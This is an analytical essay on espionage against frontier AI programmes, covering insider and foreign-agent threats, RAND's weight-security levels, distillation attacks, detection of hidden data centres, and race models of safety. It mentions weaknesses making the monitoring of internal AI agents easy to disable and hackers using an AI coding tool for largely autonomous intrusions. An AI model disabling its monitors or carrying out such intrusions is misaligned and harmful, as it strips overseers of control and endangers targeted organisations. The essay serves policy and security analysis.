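# Spying on rival AI programmes and the risk of foreign agents inside one's own

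## What a rival wants from an AI programme, and who could provide it

Espionage against AI programmes is the covert collection of information about the organisations that build the most capable AI models. These organisations, private or state-run, are called frontier AI programmes, and the usual examples are the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic. The suspected spies are rival firms and foreign governments, above all China's. A programme has reason to spy on its competitors, both to learn how advanced they are and to take whatever would let it catch up. It also has to assume that they are spying on it, perhaps through someone it employs.

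The most valuable thing to steal is the file containing a trained model's weights, the enormous set of numbers that make up the model, because whoever copies them can run it. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, calls the weights a developer's crown jewels because they embody the data, methods and processing power (compute) that went into them. RAND cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids the work and expense of training, but still needs the model's architecture, its structure before training, which he might work out from the weights. He also needs machines to run the model on, though running it cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments) at the time. He can then use the model without restrictions, and nobody can take it back.

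Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models better, are far smaller than model weights, which makes them much harder to guard. RAND observes that an engineer can carry an architecture out of a company in their head, and that many more people need to know the architecture than need to read the weights. The same must be true of most training methods. OpenAI responded in 2024 with compartmentalisation, which gives each employee access only to what their job requires. According to Babel's Ukrainian summary of Financial Times reporting, staff working on the model later released as o1, code-named Strawberry, had to check that a colleague belonged to the "Strawberry tent" before discussing it in a shared office.

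A rival who had a programme's training schedule and compute plan would know roughly how long he had to respond, though he couldn't build a model from them. The schedule gives the date by which the next model should be ready. The compute plan covers chips on order, data centres and power, which limit how large that model and its successors can be.

A rival would also want the results of tests that a programme runs on its own models and keeps to itself. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it does not plan to release and that appears stronger than Mythos, its top line at the time. The disclosure came in a risk report published on 14 August that covered events only up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon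 filters off*. Outsiders therefore had a wrong idea of where the company stood for at least a month, though it is harder to say how wrong. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi picks out two figures that suggest different gaps between the models. Model 2 scored 62.8% against 50.3% for Mythos 5 on a test of how far a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, but it was only 1.5 points ahead on a broader capability index, which he estimates is about a month of progress. A rival who had heard only that a stronger model existed would have learned little about how much stronger it was.

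A programme's safety problems also interest a rival. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the same document, describes an eleven-month lapse in which contractors' traffic, about 133 million exchanges, ran without the filters that block help with biological weapons. A competitor that had learned of this early would have known something about how carefully Anthropic was working, and might have guessed at delays to come. Other details would be more useful to an intruder. The monitoring of Anthropic's internal AI agents has weaknesses that make it easy to disable, and the company kept the specifics out of the public version.

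A rival now also has reason to want what the models discover. Daily Sabah reported that on 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency called unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies a "significant threat" to encryption, though not an immediate one. A foreign intelligence service that obtained such a discovery could use it without having the model that produced it.

### Knowing how far a rival has got, and taking what it has

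What a rival wants from an AI programme falls into two categories, and arguments about AI espionage go wrong when they confuse them. Pace intelligence is knowledge of how far the programme has got and how fast it is moving, without the means to copy it. Technique theft is stealing weights, code or methods that let the thief catch up.

Somebody who told a competitor in July 2026 that Anthropic had a Model 2, and how it scored, would have supplied pace intelligence. The competitor could have used it to change its plans but not to build anything. An engineer who steals the code of a training run commits technique theft. Technique theft can also happen without an engineer, through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. This transfers some of the capability without transferring any files. CyberScoop reports Anthropic's claim that seven laboratories based in China,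 including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, have carried out distillation attacks on its models since February 2026. OpenAI had made the same complaint about DeepSeek the year before. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts an attack as successful once it has gathered roughly 10,000 transcripts and they produce a real improvement on tests of high-risk skills such as coding.

A programme can hide its progress, its methods, or both. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, hid both how the bomb worked and the fact that anyone was building one. AI companies, by contrast, sell their results, so anybody can test a model on the day it comes out. The main thing they can hide about their progress is how far their best internal model is ahead of the best one on sale. They can keep their methods secret for much longer.

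Some secrets, such as unreleased evaluation results, can reveal both a programme's pace and its methods. Suppose that in mid-2024 a rival had obtained an internal OpenAI chart showing that Strawberry's test scores rose as the model spent longer on each problem. The rival could use the height of the curve to judge how far ahead OpenAI was, which is pace intelligence. It could also learn from the curve's shape which method had worked, and a competent research team that knows which of twenty ideas to pursue can skip most of the search. The spy who passed on the chart would not need to know which kind of information his employer wanted.

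Model weights are also much larger than facts about a programme's progress, which matters for defence. Frontier weights run to terabytes, and RAND treats their size as an advantage to the defender because copying that much data is comparatively easy to notice or block. Limits on outgoing traffic won't stop a fact such as "they finished training in June", which an employee can pass on in conversation.

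### Foreign agents and other insiders

An insider is a person with authorised access who misuses it, for whatever motive. A foreign agent is an insider who acts for a foreign state. An arrest at OpenAI in October 2026 and the claim that Chinese spies already work inside the American laboratories have drawn attention to foreign agents, a term that covers at least four quite different careers.

A planted agent works for the foreign state before he applies for the job. RAND lists this route as "candidate placement". The state can choose someone with the right training and a clean record, but it has to wait for him to get hired and cannot decide which team he will join.

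An agent recruited in place was honest when hired, and a foreign service approached him later with money or an appeal to ambition, grievance or loyalty. The service does not have to wait for him to gain access, because it can choose someone who already has it. Background checks at hiring cannot detect the recruitment because it has not happened yet.

A coerced agent cooperates under threat, for instance against relatives within the foreign state's reach, or because its intelligence service has learned something he wants to hide. RAND calls this extortion. He may be the least reliable of the four to the state because he cooperates unwillingly, and an employer who could offer him protection might first learn of the approach from him.

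Finally, some agents volunteer, contacting the foreign intelligence service on their own initiative. RAND's list of human routes has no separate entry for them; they presumably fall under "bribes and cooperation". They are difficult for counterintelligence, the work of detecting and stopping a rival's spying, because there is no recruiter to watch and no recruitment attempt for a loyal colleague to report.

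An employee who steals for a rival firm, or for a company he plans to start, differs from all of these. He may do just as much damage, but he generally wants methods, code or weights he can use. Information about the programme's pace is worth little to him once he has changed jobs. A state may want reports for years, and it can give its agent training, equipment and a safe place to flee to. Many insiders fit neither description. According to ai.rud.is, contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw in a data platform in April 2026 to get a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview. They had access to that model for about two weeks, though Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning of it and fixed the flaw the same day. Nothing in the account ties them to a government.

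When someone copies a file, the laboratory's access log entry looks the same whether the file is going to an intelligence service, a competitor or a private hard drive, so the laboratory cannot easily tell these cases apart.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND tried to make it possible to judge how well a laboratory can resist any of this. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, catalogued 38 ways to steal weights, and sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill. For each class they defined a security level, from SL1 to SL5, as the protection needed to stop those attackers.

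| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it adds concerning staff |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Basic security training for new employees |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Regular training, and drills to find careless employees |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | An insider-threat programme; joint approval for sensitive access |
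| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Occasional integrity tests of employees; vetting of investors |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Supervision of everyone who enters the place where the weights are |

An organisation gets most of SL1 by using modern cloud services and commercial security products sensibly. SL2 requires applying ordinary security measures to every system and gathering all copies of the weights onto a few monitored ones. SL2 includes no measures specifically against insiders, who RAND warns are among the biggest risks at this level.

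SL3 is the first level that takes insiders into account. It assumes that the attacker already has some unauthorised access, so it reduces the number of people who may touch the weights and makes everyone else work through software that resists copying. Two independent layers of defence must protect the weights. SL4, which is meant to stop attackers who can mount more than a hundred operations a year, requires four layers. It also requires hardware limits on how fast data can leave, because software alone is no longer trusted at the critical points. SL5 requires eight layers and, except for models in commercial use, a network with no connection to the outside world. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security agencies.

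On RAND's scale, a disgruntled employee who acts alone is an SL3 problem. RAND's classes of attacker are cumulative, each having all the capabilities of those below it, so an employee backed by an intelligence service is an SL4 problem, or an SL5 one if the state cares enough. Meeting SL3 would therefore not be enough to protect against a foreign agent.

The levels also measure only the protection of weights, which is their most important limit for pace intelligence. RAND deliberately excluded architecture, training data and source code, and the levels do not cover test results or schedules either. A laboratory could in principle meet SL5 even if half its staff knew the date of the next training run.

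The experts were close to unanimous that insiders are a serious risk, but they differed widely on how feasible it is to bribe or extort staff or place an agent inside. Some thought model weights cannbe safe unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Many of the national security experts said that the great majority of top-level state operations they knew of had never become public, which is a reason to distrust any estimate based on detected cases.

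### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stand at or just below RAND's SL3. According to Daily Sabah, the report relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes one named expert who supports the report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". The rating is not a certification, since RAND offered its levels as rough benchmarks and expressly not as a compliance regime. Neither company contested the rating in its reply, at least as Politis' *Ευάλωτα σε κρατικές κυβερνοεπιθέσεις τα συστήματα της OpenAI και της Anthropic* summarises the replies. Anthropic acknowledged that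 it needs to invest more and called the protection of models a matter of national security. OpenAI said that protection is a core priority and that it uses several layers of defence.

Anthropic's own security standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), is separate from RAND's similarly named scale. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives protecting model weights from theft as one of the standard's aims. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic had already acknowledged in its August risk report that ASL-3 covers cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate espionage, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers with novel means of breaking in. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the higher standard needed to cover them. This admission deserves more weight than the anonymous rating, because a company has little reason to invent such a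 weakness.

The term "sophisticated insider" may mislead, because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rulebook for dangerous models, has defined it by access rather than skill. The definition covers anyone who has standing access to the systems that process the weights, or who can request time-limited access. That wording could include people at the cloud companies that host the models.

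Anthropic has defences against the ordinary insider, including two-person approval for access to weights and limits on outgoing data, but it expects protecting the weights to get harder. According to ai.rud.is' summary, this is partly because stealing the weights becomes comparatively more attractive as Anthropic makes distillation and anonymous use more difficult. Rosen told the Financial Times that stronger protection would mean isolating systems, tightening control of suppliers and restricting what employees can access, and that these steps could slow model development.

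A spy with enough access to assure a rival that a programme has slowed down can usually steal from it too. A laboratory that keeps spies out to protect its model weights therefore also prevents them from giving the rival that assurance.

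## How one side can find out how fast the other is moving

A rival can learn much about an AI programme's pace without using spies. Companies publish papers and sell models, chip shipments pass through customs, and a large data centre is visible from orbit. Covert sources such as break-ins, intercepted messages and human agents are most useful after a company has finished a model but before it sells it, when the company knows things about its progress that outsiders can't test.

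### Papers and released models

A released model is the most solid evidence of a programme's progress, because rivals can test it themselves instead of trusting the company's figures. But it only shows what the company could do when it finished training, often months before the release. Published papers can be even more out of date, and they cover only the methods a company is willing to share. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends monitoring published papers systematically, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, collects scientific literature, but cautions that this is likely to work only against people who are not hiding their research.

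The delay matters less when progress is steady. *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole's (2026) testimony to Congress as head of the industry-supported Frontier Model Forum, gives an example. In early 2025, when scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, were roughly 60%, a team of researchers extrapolated that they would reach 87% a year later. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%, and Anthropic reported 93% for Mythos that spring. A rival with no access to any laboratory could have made the same forecast. Public tests of hacking skill would help the rival less, because, Meserole warns, many models now score so highly on them that the results no longer show improvement.

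DeepSeek-R1, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, is the usual example given against relying on public evidence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) notes that R1 cost considerably less than American frontier models and needed much less infrastructure, and that senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. But Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites later analysis suggesting that a naive extrapolation of scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it, could have predicted R1's performance. She adds that the headline training cost is disputed. If that analysis is right, the Americans had enough information but misread it, and better spying would not have helped much.

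Distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, makes released models harder to interpret. Meserole points out that the new model acquires the old one's skills but not its safeguards. The distiller learns little about the competitor's pace, because the answers come from a model that is already available and don't include test results for the next one. Third parties may also misjudge the distiller's pace. The new model's scores are a fair measure of what it can do today, but they partly reflect the quality of the model it was trained on, so they are a poor guide to how fast the distiller's own researchers could progress alone.

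### Chips, power and buildings

A company orders chips and starts building a data centre well before it trains a model there, so a rival who follows the purchases and construction can estimate early what the company will be able to train. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and it attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming the owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Locating chips is harder than finding their owners. Epoch has identified the buildings for only 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large sites.

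Trade records can help reveal hidden data centres. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), a sudden surge in imports of AI chips, far beyond what a region's known data centres need, would suggest that somebody was building another. A state could avoid such a surge by making its own chips, using older ones or smuggling chips in. To counter smuggling, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) proposes that investigators watch smuggling networks and the chip repair trade.

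Data centres are recognisable in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how this clue becomes weaker at smaller sites, measuring size in H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia AI chip).

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling visible from outside | How it compares with ordinary buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very unusual on a building of about 2,000 square metres |
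| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have the same |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings have them |

The 10 MW limit comes from a single open study, in which a computer program found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may well do better, but frontier training normally uses far more power than that anyway. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW.

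A determined state could try to hide a site of that size. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this difficult but cannot rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so the power need not come from the public grid. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that putting 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed is technically feasible, but large training runs currently need a lot of hands-on maintenance, which is extremely difficult under water. Mines would be easier, and an ordinary industrial building easier still, because its deliveries and staff would not seem unusual.

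Electricity use can also indicate how much computing a site does. Wasil and colleagues suggest converting the energy that reaches a data centre into a rough count of the operations its chips perform, which would let a rival estimate the largest training run the site could have completed. The count would not show whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions. Hastings-Woodhouse draws a comparison with nuclear inspectors, who can measure how far a state has enriched its uranium. An inspector at an AI data centre would find no physical trace of what the chips had computed.

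### Break-ins and intercepted messages

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The New York Times, which revealed the breach in July 2024, reported that the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told employees and the board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. The executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

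A rival's internal forum is close to an ideal source of intelligence about how fast it is moving. Employees discuss results there soon after getting them, including failures that never appear in a paper, so a spy who can read the forum has nearly current information. The spy may still miss compute plans and anything else that managers keep to themselves, and has to allow for researchers who are too optimistic about their own projects. The breach was first publicly reported more than a year after it happened, so the absence of reported breaches at other laboratories is weak evidence that nobody is reading their forums.

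Other accounts of intrusions at AI companies are vaguer. Perrigo, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, describes an investigation by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. Gladstone learned of one attack on a leading American company's AI data centre in which the attackers stole intellectual property. A former OpenAI researcher also told the firm that two weaknesses could have let a state steal model weights, and that OpenAI left one of them open for months after somebody reported it on the company's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that the claims appeared outdated. Outsiders cannot easily settle such a dispute. Even the RAND-scale ratings of December 2026 have this problem, because RAND made them without access to Anthropic's systems, according to an Anthropic statement reported in The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach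 US agencies, NYT reports*.

AI is now reducing the human work that intrusion requires. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that hackers had used its Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including major technology firms. The model did 80–90% of the work and only a few attempts succeeded, according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*. Anthropic attributed the campaign to the Chinese state "with high confidence", while China's embassy called the attribution "unfounded speculation".

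On 4 December 2026 the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of using an AI tool called Artex to breach several US agencies, including networks used by the CIA and FBI. China again denied involvement. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* adds that the CIA system was unclassified and used to analyse open-source intelligence, and that investigators had not established whether the hackers obtained anything particularly sensitive. In an alert on 13 November, the FBI had warned that intruders using Artex had in some cases gained privileged access in under three hours, but it did not blame China for the agency breaches in that alert.

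None of the agencies in these reports is an AI laboratory. The reports matter for tracking a rival's pace mostly because a service that can break into many organisations at once can also update what it knows more often. A foreign service could also learn about a laboratory's progress by breaking into a government office instead of the laboratory, because many developers voluntarily share information with the US government, including through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models. Nothing in the December reports suggests that this happened.

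Intercepted communications can reveal what people intend to do, which satellites and released models cannot. For example, someone who intercepts a message about bringing a training run forward by a month learns of the change as soon as they read it. But interception yields fragments, and it misses whatever people say face to face or encrypt well enough. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes interception for finding secret projects and cites as precedent a 2004 British review of intelligence on weapons of mass destruction. That review covered successes, such as the exposure of Libya's nuclear programme, but also the faulty intelligence on Iraq.

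### People who change jobs, and agents who stay

A researcher who moves to a competitor inevitably brings knowledge of how fast his old employer was progressing. Even if he keeps every promise of confidentiality, he knows which approaches disappointed his old employer and roughly when its next model was due, and this will influence what he suggests in his new job. His knowledge starts going out of date the day he leaves. It also covers only what he was allowed to see, so it is less valuable if his old employer compartmentalised its work.

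States can learn about a rival's AI programme by following its researchers' careers, without speaking to anyone. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect intelligence agencies to watch a rival's AI researchers for changes in behaviour that suggest they have joined a secret project. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that the US government keep a list of the most important Chinese researchers and organisations. Tracking people this way might show that a project had started, but would show little about how well it was going.

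A human agent inside the programme can report on its progress, including the scores of a model that the company will never sell, for as long as he keeps his job. He could also report that a promised slowdown was a sham. How much he knows depends on where he works. Scher and colleagues point out that a data centre involves researchers, operators, cooling technicians and hardware vendors, among many others. A technician might know when a hall of chips went into service but not what it was training. Whoever he is spying for also has to decide whether to believe him, often with no second source.

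These opportunities are probably unequal. AI Frontiers argues that Chinese laboratories are much harder to infiltrate than Western ones because they have close ties to the government and the state has more freedom to conduct domestic surveillance. But leading Chinese firms increasingly release open models, which anyone can study. The United States may therefore know a lot about what Chinese companies have finished but little about what they are working on. China has a better chance of learning about both finished and unfinished work at American companies.

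### Whether deterrence can rely on this information

During the Cold War, satellites could photograph missile silos, and the number of silos was a good guide to a country's strength. Arms-control treaties from SALT I onwards barred each side from interfering with the other's monitoring. The number of chips in a data centre is a weaker guide to an AI programme's strength, because a better training method can improve a model on the same hardware without any visible change to the building. A company may also run its best model only internally.

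This is awkward for a proposal that depends on rivals watching each other. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the major powers can deter one another from a bid for AI dominance, because each would sabotage a rival that came close. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The sabotage could escalate from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Deterrence only works if each state can tell when a rival is getting close to superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain.

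AI Frontiers calls tracking a rival's progress an observability problem, for four reasons. States would watch compute, chips and data centres, which are unreliable proxies because a new algorithm or architecture may matter more. Progress may come in bursts too quick for intelligence agencies to follow. The work is spread over many laboratories, at least a dozen in the United States. Finally, the spying that MAIM requires could raise tensions because it also makes theft possible.

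The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a surge towards superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new architecture and do nothing until it is too late. If each government knows that the other could make the first mistake, each has a reason to strike before it is attacked in error. I find the first mistake more worrying because a government can see its rival's chips but not what they are for.

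Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang anticipated part of this objection. They argue that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, so states don't have to rely on espionage alone. They also expect AI-assisted verification to help once development needs fewer central facilities. AI Frontiers replies that these verification tools do not exist yet and may arrive only after AI has passed the thresholds that matter.

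Researchers who study how to detect covert projects suggest a more practical approach, combining sources that fail in different ways. Wasil and colleagues describe five methods that a state can use without the other's permission: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. They also give a way to evade each one. A state could pump a data centre's heat into a large body of water, place the building inside a power plant, or buy chips through shell companies, but it is harder to do all of these at once without anyone talking.

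*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle expose a violation by itself. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that sample the data passing between chips, and sensors that record measurements such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The technical layers need the other side's cooperation and more research. The human ones are available sooner, and they rely on how hard it is to get the hundreds of people who typically work on a frontier model to keep the same secret.

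Layering several detection methods makes a site harder to hide, but it helps less when the site is small. Suppose, for illustration, that three methods each miss a hidden site 40% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three miss it only 6.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). But a small site uses less power, needs fewer chips and employs fewer people, so every method is more likely to miss it. If each method misses a small site 90% of the time, all three miss it 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

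Small sites are also becoming more useful. Koopmanschap and Barten note that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a dangerous capability. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) concludes that deterrence could slow AI progress but probably not halt it permanently, because big data centres will eventually become unnecessary. Automation weakens the human layers as well. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that AI may reduce the number of people a project needs, and they rate the effectiveness of all three human layers as unclear.

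The detection work therefore answers only part of the objection. It gives good reason to think that a state could find a very large undeclared data centre, at least for now, but the state still wouldn't know how capable the model inside was. A rival's released models set a minimum for its progress, and its compute gives a rough idea of the maximum. Only people or documents from inside the programme can narrow that range much.

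### What governments ask their agencies to find out

American policy has covered both protecting the country's AI secrets and gathering intelligence on foreign AI projects. In October 2024, President Biden signed a memorandum giving officials 90 days to review intelligence priorities, so that agencies could better identify foreign intelligence threats to the American AI sector and related industries such as chipmaking. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended collecting and distributing intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that might affect national security. It also called for regular comparisons of how far the security establishments of the United States, its competitors and its adversaries had adopted AI.

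Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee on 21 July 2026 that protection against spying was failing. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) quotes Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, who said China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier model companies. H.R. McMaster, Trump's former national security adviser, said counterterrorism after 2001 had drawn resources away from tracking China's efforts to embed spies and researchers in American firms. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, expected AI to help detect human spies and wanted stricter action against chip smuggling.

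The White House had by then directed national security agencies to help protect advanced American AI. But according to Defense One, it had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one in its orders on quantum computing, which give the FBI and the intelligence agencies specific protective tasks. Mehta reports that Brianna Rosen, the former National Security Council official who criticised OpenAI's and Anthropic's security, also wants the companies to receive classified threat assessments.

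China worries about the same exposure. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would disclose confidential information about China's progress. After the agency breaches, President Trump told Fox News, "We spy on China, they spy on us," according to Gulf News.

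An agency's estimate of a rival's pace can also be biased by the interests of the people who use it. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that any US government project to build human-level AI should have its own intelligence division, strictly separate from the teams that build the models. Builders who also assessed China's progress would have an incentive to exaggerate it, because a close race would justify going faster.

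## How knowing a rival's position changes the incentive to race

An exaggerated estimate of a rival's progress can do harm because a team that thinks its rival is close may save time by cutting back on safety. An accurate estimate can have the same effect if the rival is close. Several researchers have built mathematical models of this pressure. The models discussed here leave out agreements between teams, so each team does what is best for itself given what it expects the others to do.

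### How a lead pays for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI succeeds rather than causing a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 causes a disaster 30% of the time.

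A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out higher values, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the trailing team to overtake. If the leader's safety level is s and the trailing team lets it win, the trailing team can expect (1 − e) × s. To overtake, the trailing team must sacrifice enough safety to make up the whole lead, which means choosing a safety level just below s − lead. Since it values its own success at 1, overtaking is also worth just under s − lead. It has no reason to overtake as long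 as

s − lead ≤ (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s ≤ lead / e.

The leader picks the highest safety level that meets this condition, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, that level is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. The trailing team then expects a payoff of about 0.2 whether it overtakes or not. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6 instead, the trailing team could get nearly 0.4 by overtaking but only 0.3 by staying behind, so it would overtake.

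Suppose the trailing team steals some of the leader's methods and halves the lead to 0.1. The leader has to give up half its precautions to stay ahead, so its safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80%. The trailing team still loses the race in this example, so the danger comes from the leader.

This assumes that the leader discovers the theft. Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss secret theft, but their payoffs are enough to work out what would happen. A leader that still believed its lead was 0.2 would keep its safety level at 0.4. A thief who knew this could overtake with a safety level just under 0.3, and overtaking would be worth more to the thief than the 0.2 expected from staying behind. The chance of disaster would then be about 70%. In this example, discovering the theft lets the leader win but makes the race more dangerous.

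### Three states of knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases: no team knows any capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows all of them. They assume each capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. When µ is large, the gaps in capability between teams are usually too large to close by skimping on safety. When µ is small, skimping on safety matters more than capability.

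In the case of complete ignorance, every team chooses the same safety level, µ / (e × n), where n is the number of teams. When each of two teams knows only its own capability, it chooses that capability divided by 1 + e, so stronger teams are more careful. When both know everything, the leader chooses lead / e, as above. No safety level can exceed 1. Averaged over all the capabilities the two teams might have, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

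| Enmity (e) | Upper limit of capability (µ) | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is always the safest case. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI developers were close to it, because they knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was or which route would work. It doesn't describe companies that constantly test their own models well. The last two columns matter more for espionage, because if both sides successfully spied on each other's progress, they would go from knowing only their own capability to knowing both.

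The table shows that knowing a rival's capabilities reduces the danger when both enmity and µ are low. At an enmity of 0.5, the effect reverses when µ reaches about 1.67. The paper's abstract oversimplifies this by saying that the danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities, but the body of the paper includes the exception.

The reversal happens because the two cases are dangerous for different reasons. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risk. But the stronger team always wins, so a weak team can win only if the other is even weaker, and the chance of this falls quickly as µ grows (in proportion to 1/µ²). If the teams know each other's capabilities, the winner takes risks when the other team is close behind. The chance of a close race also falls as µ grows, but more slowly (in proportion to 1/µ).

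Adding competitors makes shared knowledge more dangerous. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 2, the chance of disaster when everyone knows everything rises from 23% with two teams to 45% with five, because the leader is more likely to have a rival close behind.

### When the higher score does not always win

In this model a team with a slightly higher score wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption. They keep the same trade-off between safety and performance, for two states, but make the outcome partly a matter of luck. If k₁ and k₂ are the two scores, the first state wins with probability

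exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂)).

The decisiveness of the race, m, measures how much a small advantage in score improves a state's chance of winning. A state that is ahead by 0.1 wins 50% of the time if m = 0, 55% if m = 2, 73% if m = 10 and over 99% if m = 50. As m grows without limit, the state with the higher score becomes certain to win and the model turns into Armstrong's.

Emery-Xu and colleagues computed the chance of disaster at different values of m, with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44. When m is above 6, the race is more dangerous if the states know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own, and below 6 the reverse is true. The threshold of 6 holds only for those values of enmity and µ, and nobody has a way to measure m for a real race, so the useful result is that knowing a rival's capabilities can make a race more or less dangerous, depending on m.

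A tied race helps explain the switch. Under Armstrong's assumption, two teams of equal capability that know they are equal have a lead of zero between them, so they take no precautions and disaster is certain. In the model with luck, each has a 50% chance of winning. Giving up a little safety raises that chance at a rate of m/4, and winning instead of losing is worth e × s. But it also makes the team's own AI more dangerous in the half of cases where it wins. The gain and the cost balance when

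(m / 4) × e × s = 1/2, so s = 2 / (m × e).

With an enmity of 0.5, equally matched teams choose a safety level of 0.2 if m = 20 and 0.5 if m = 8. They take full precautions if m is 4 or less. When teams know each other's positions, the closest races are the most dangerous, but they become much safer if being reckless no longer guarantees a win.

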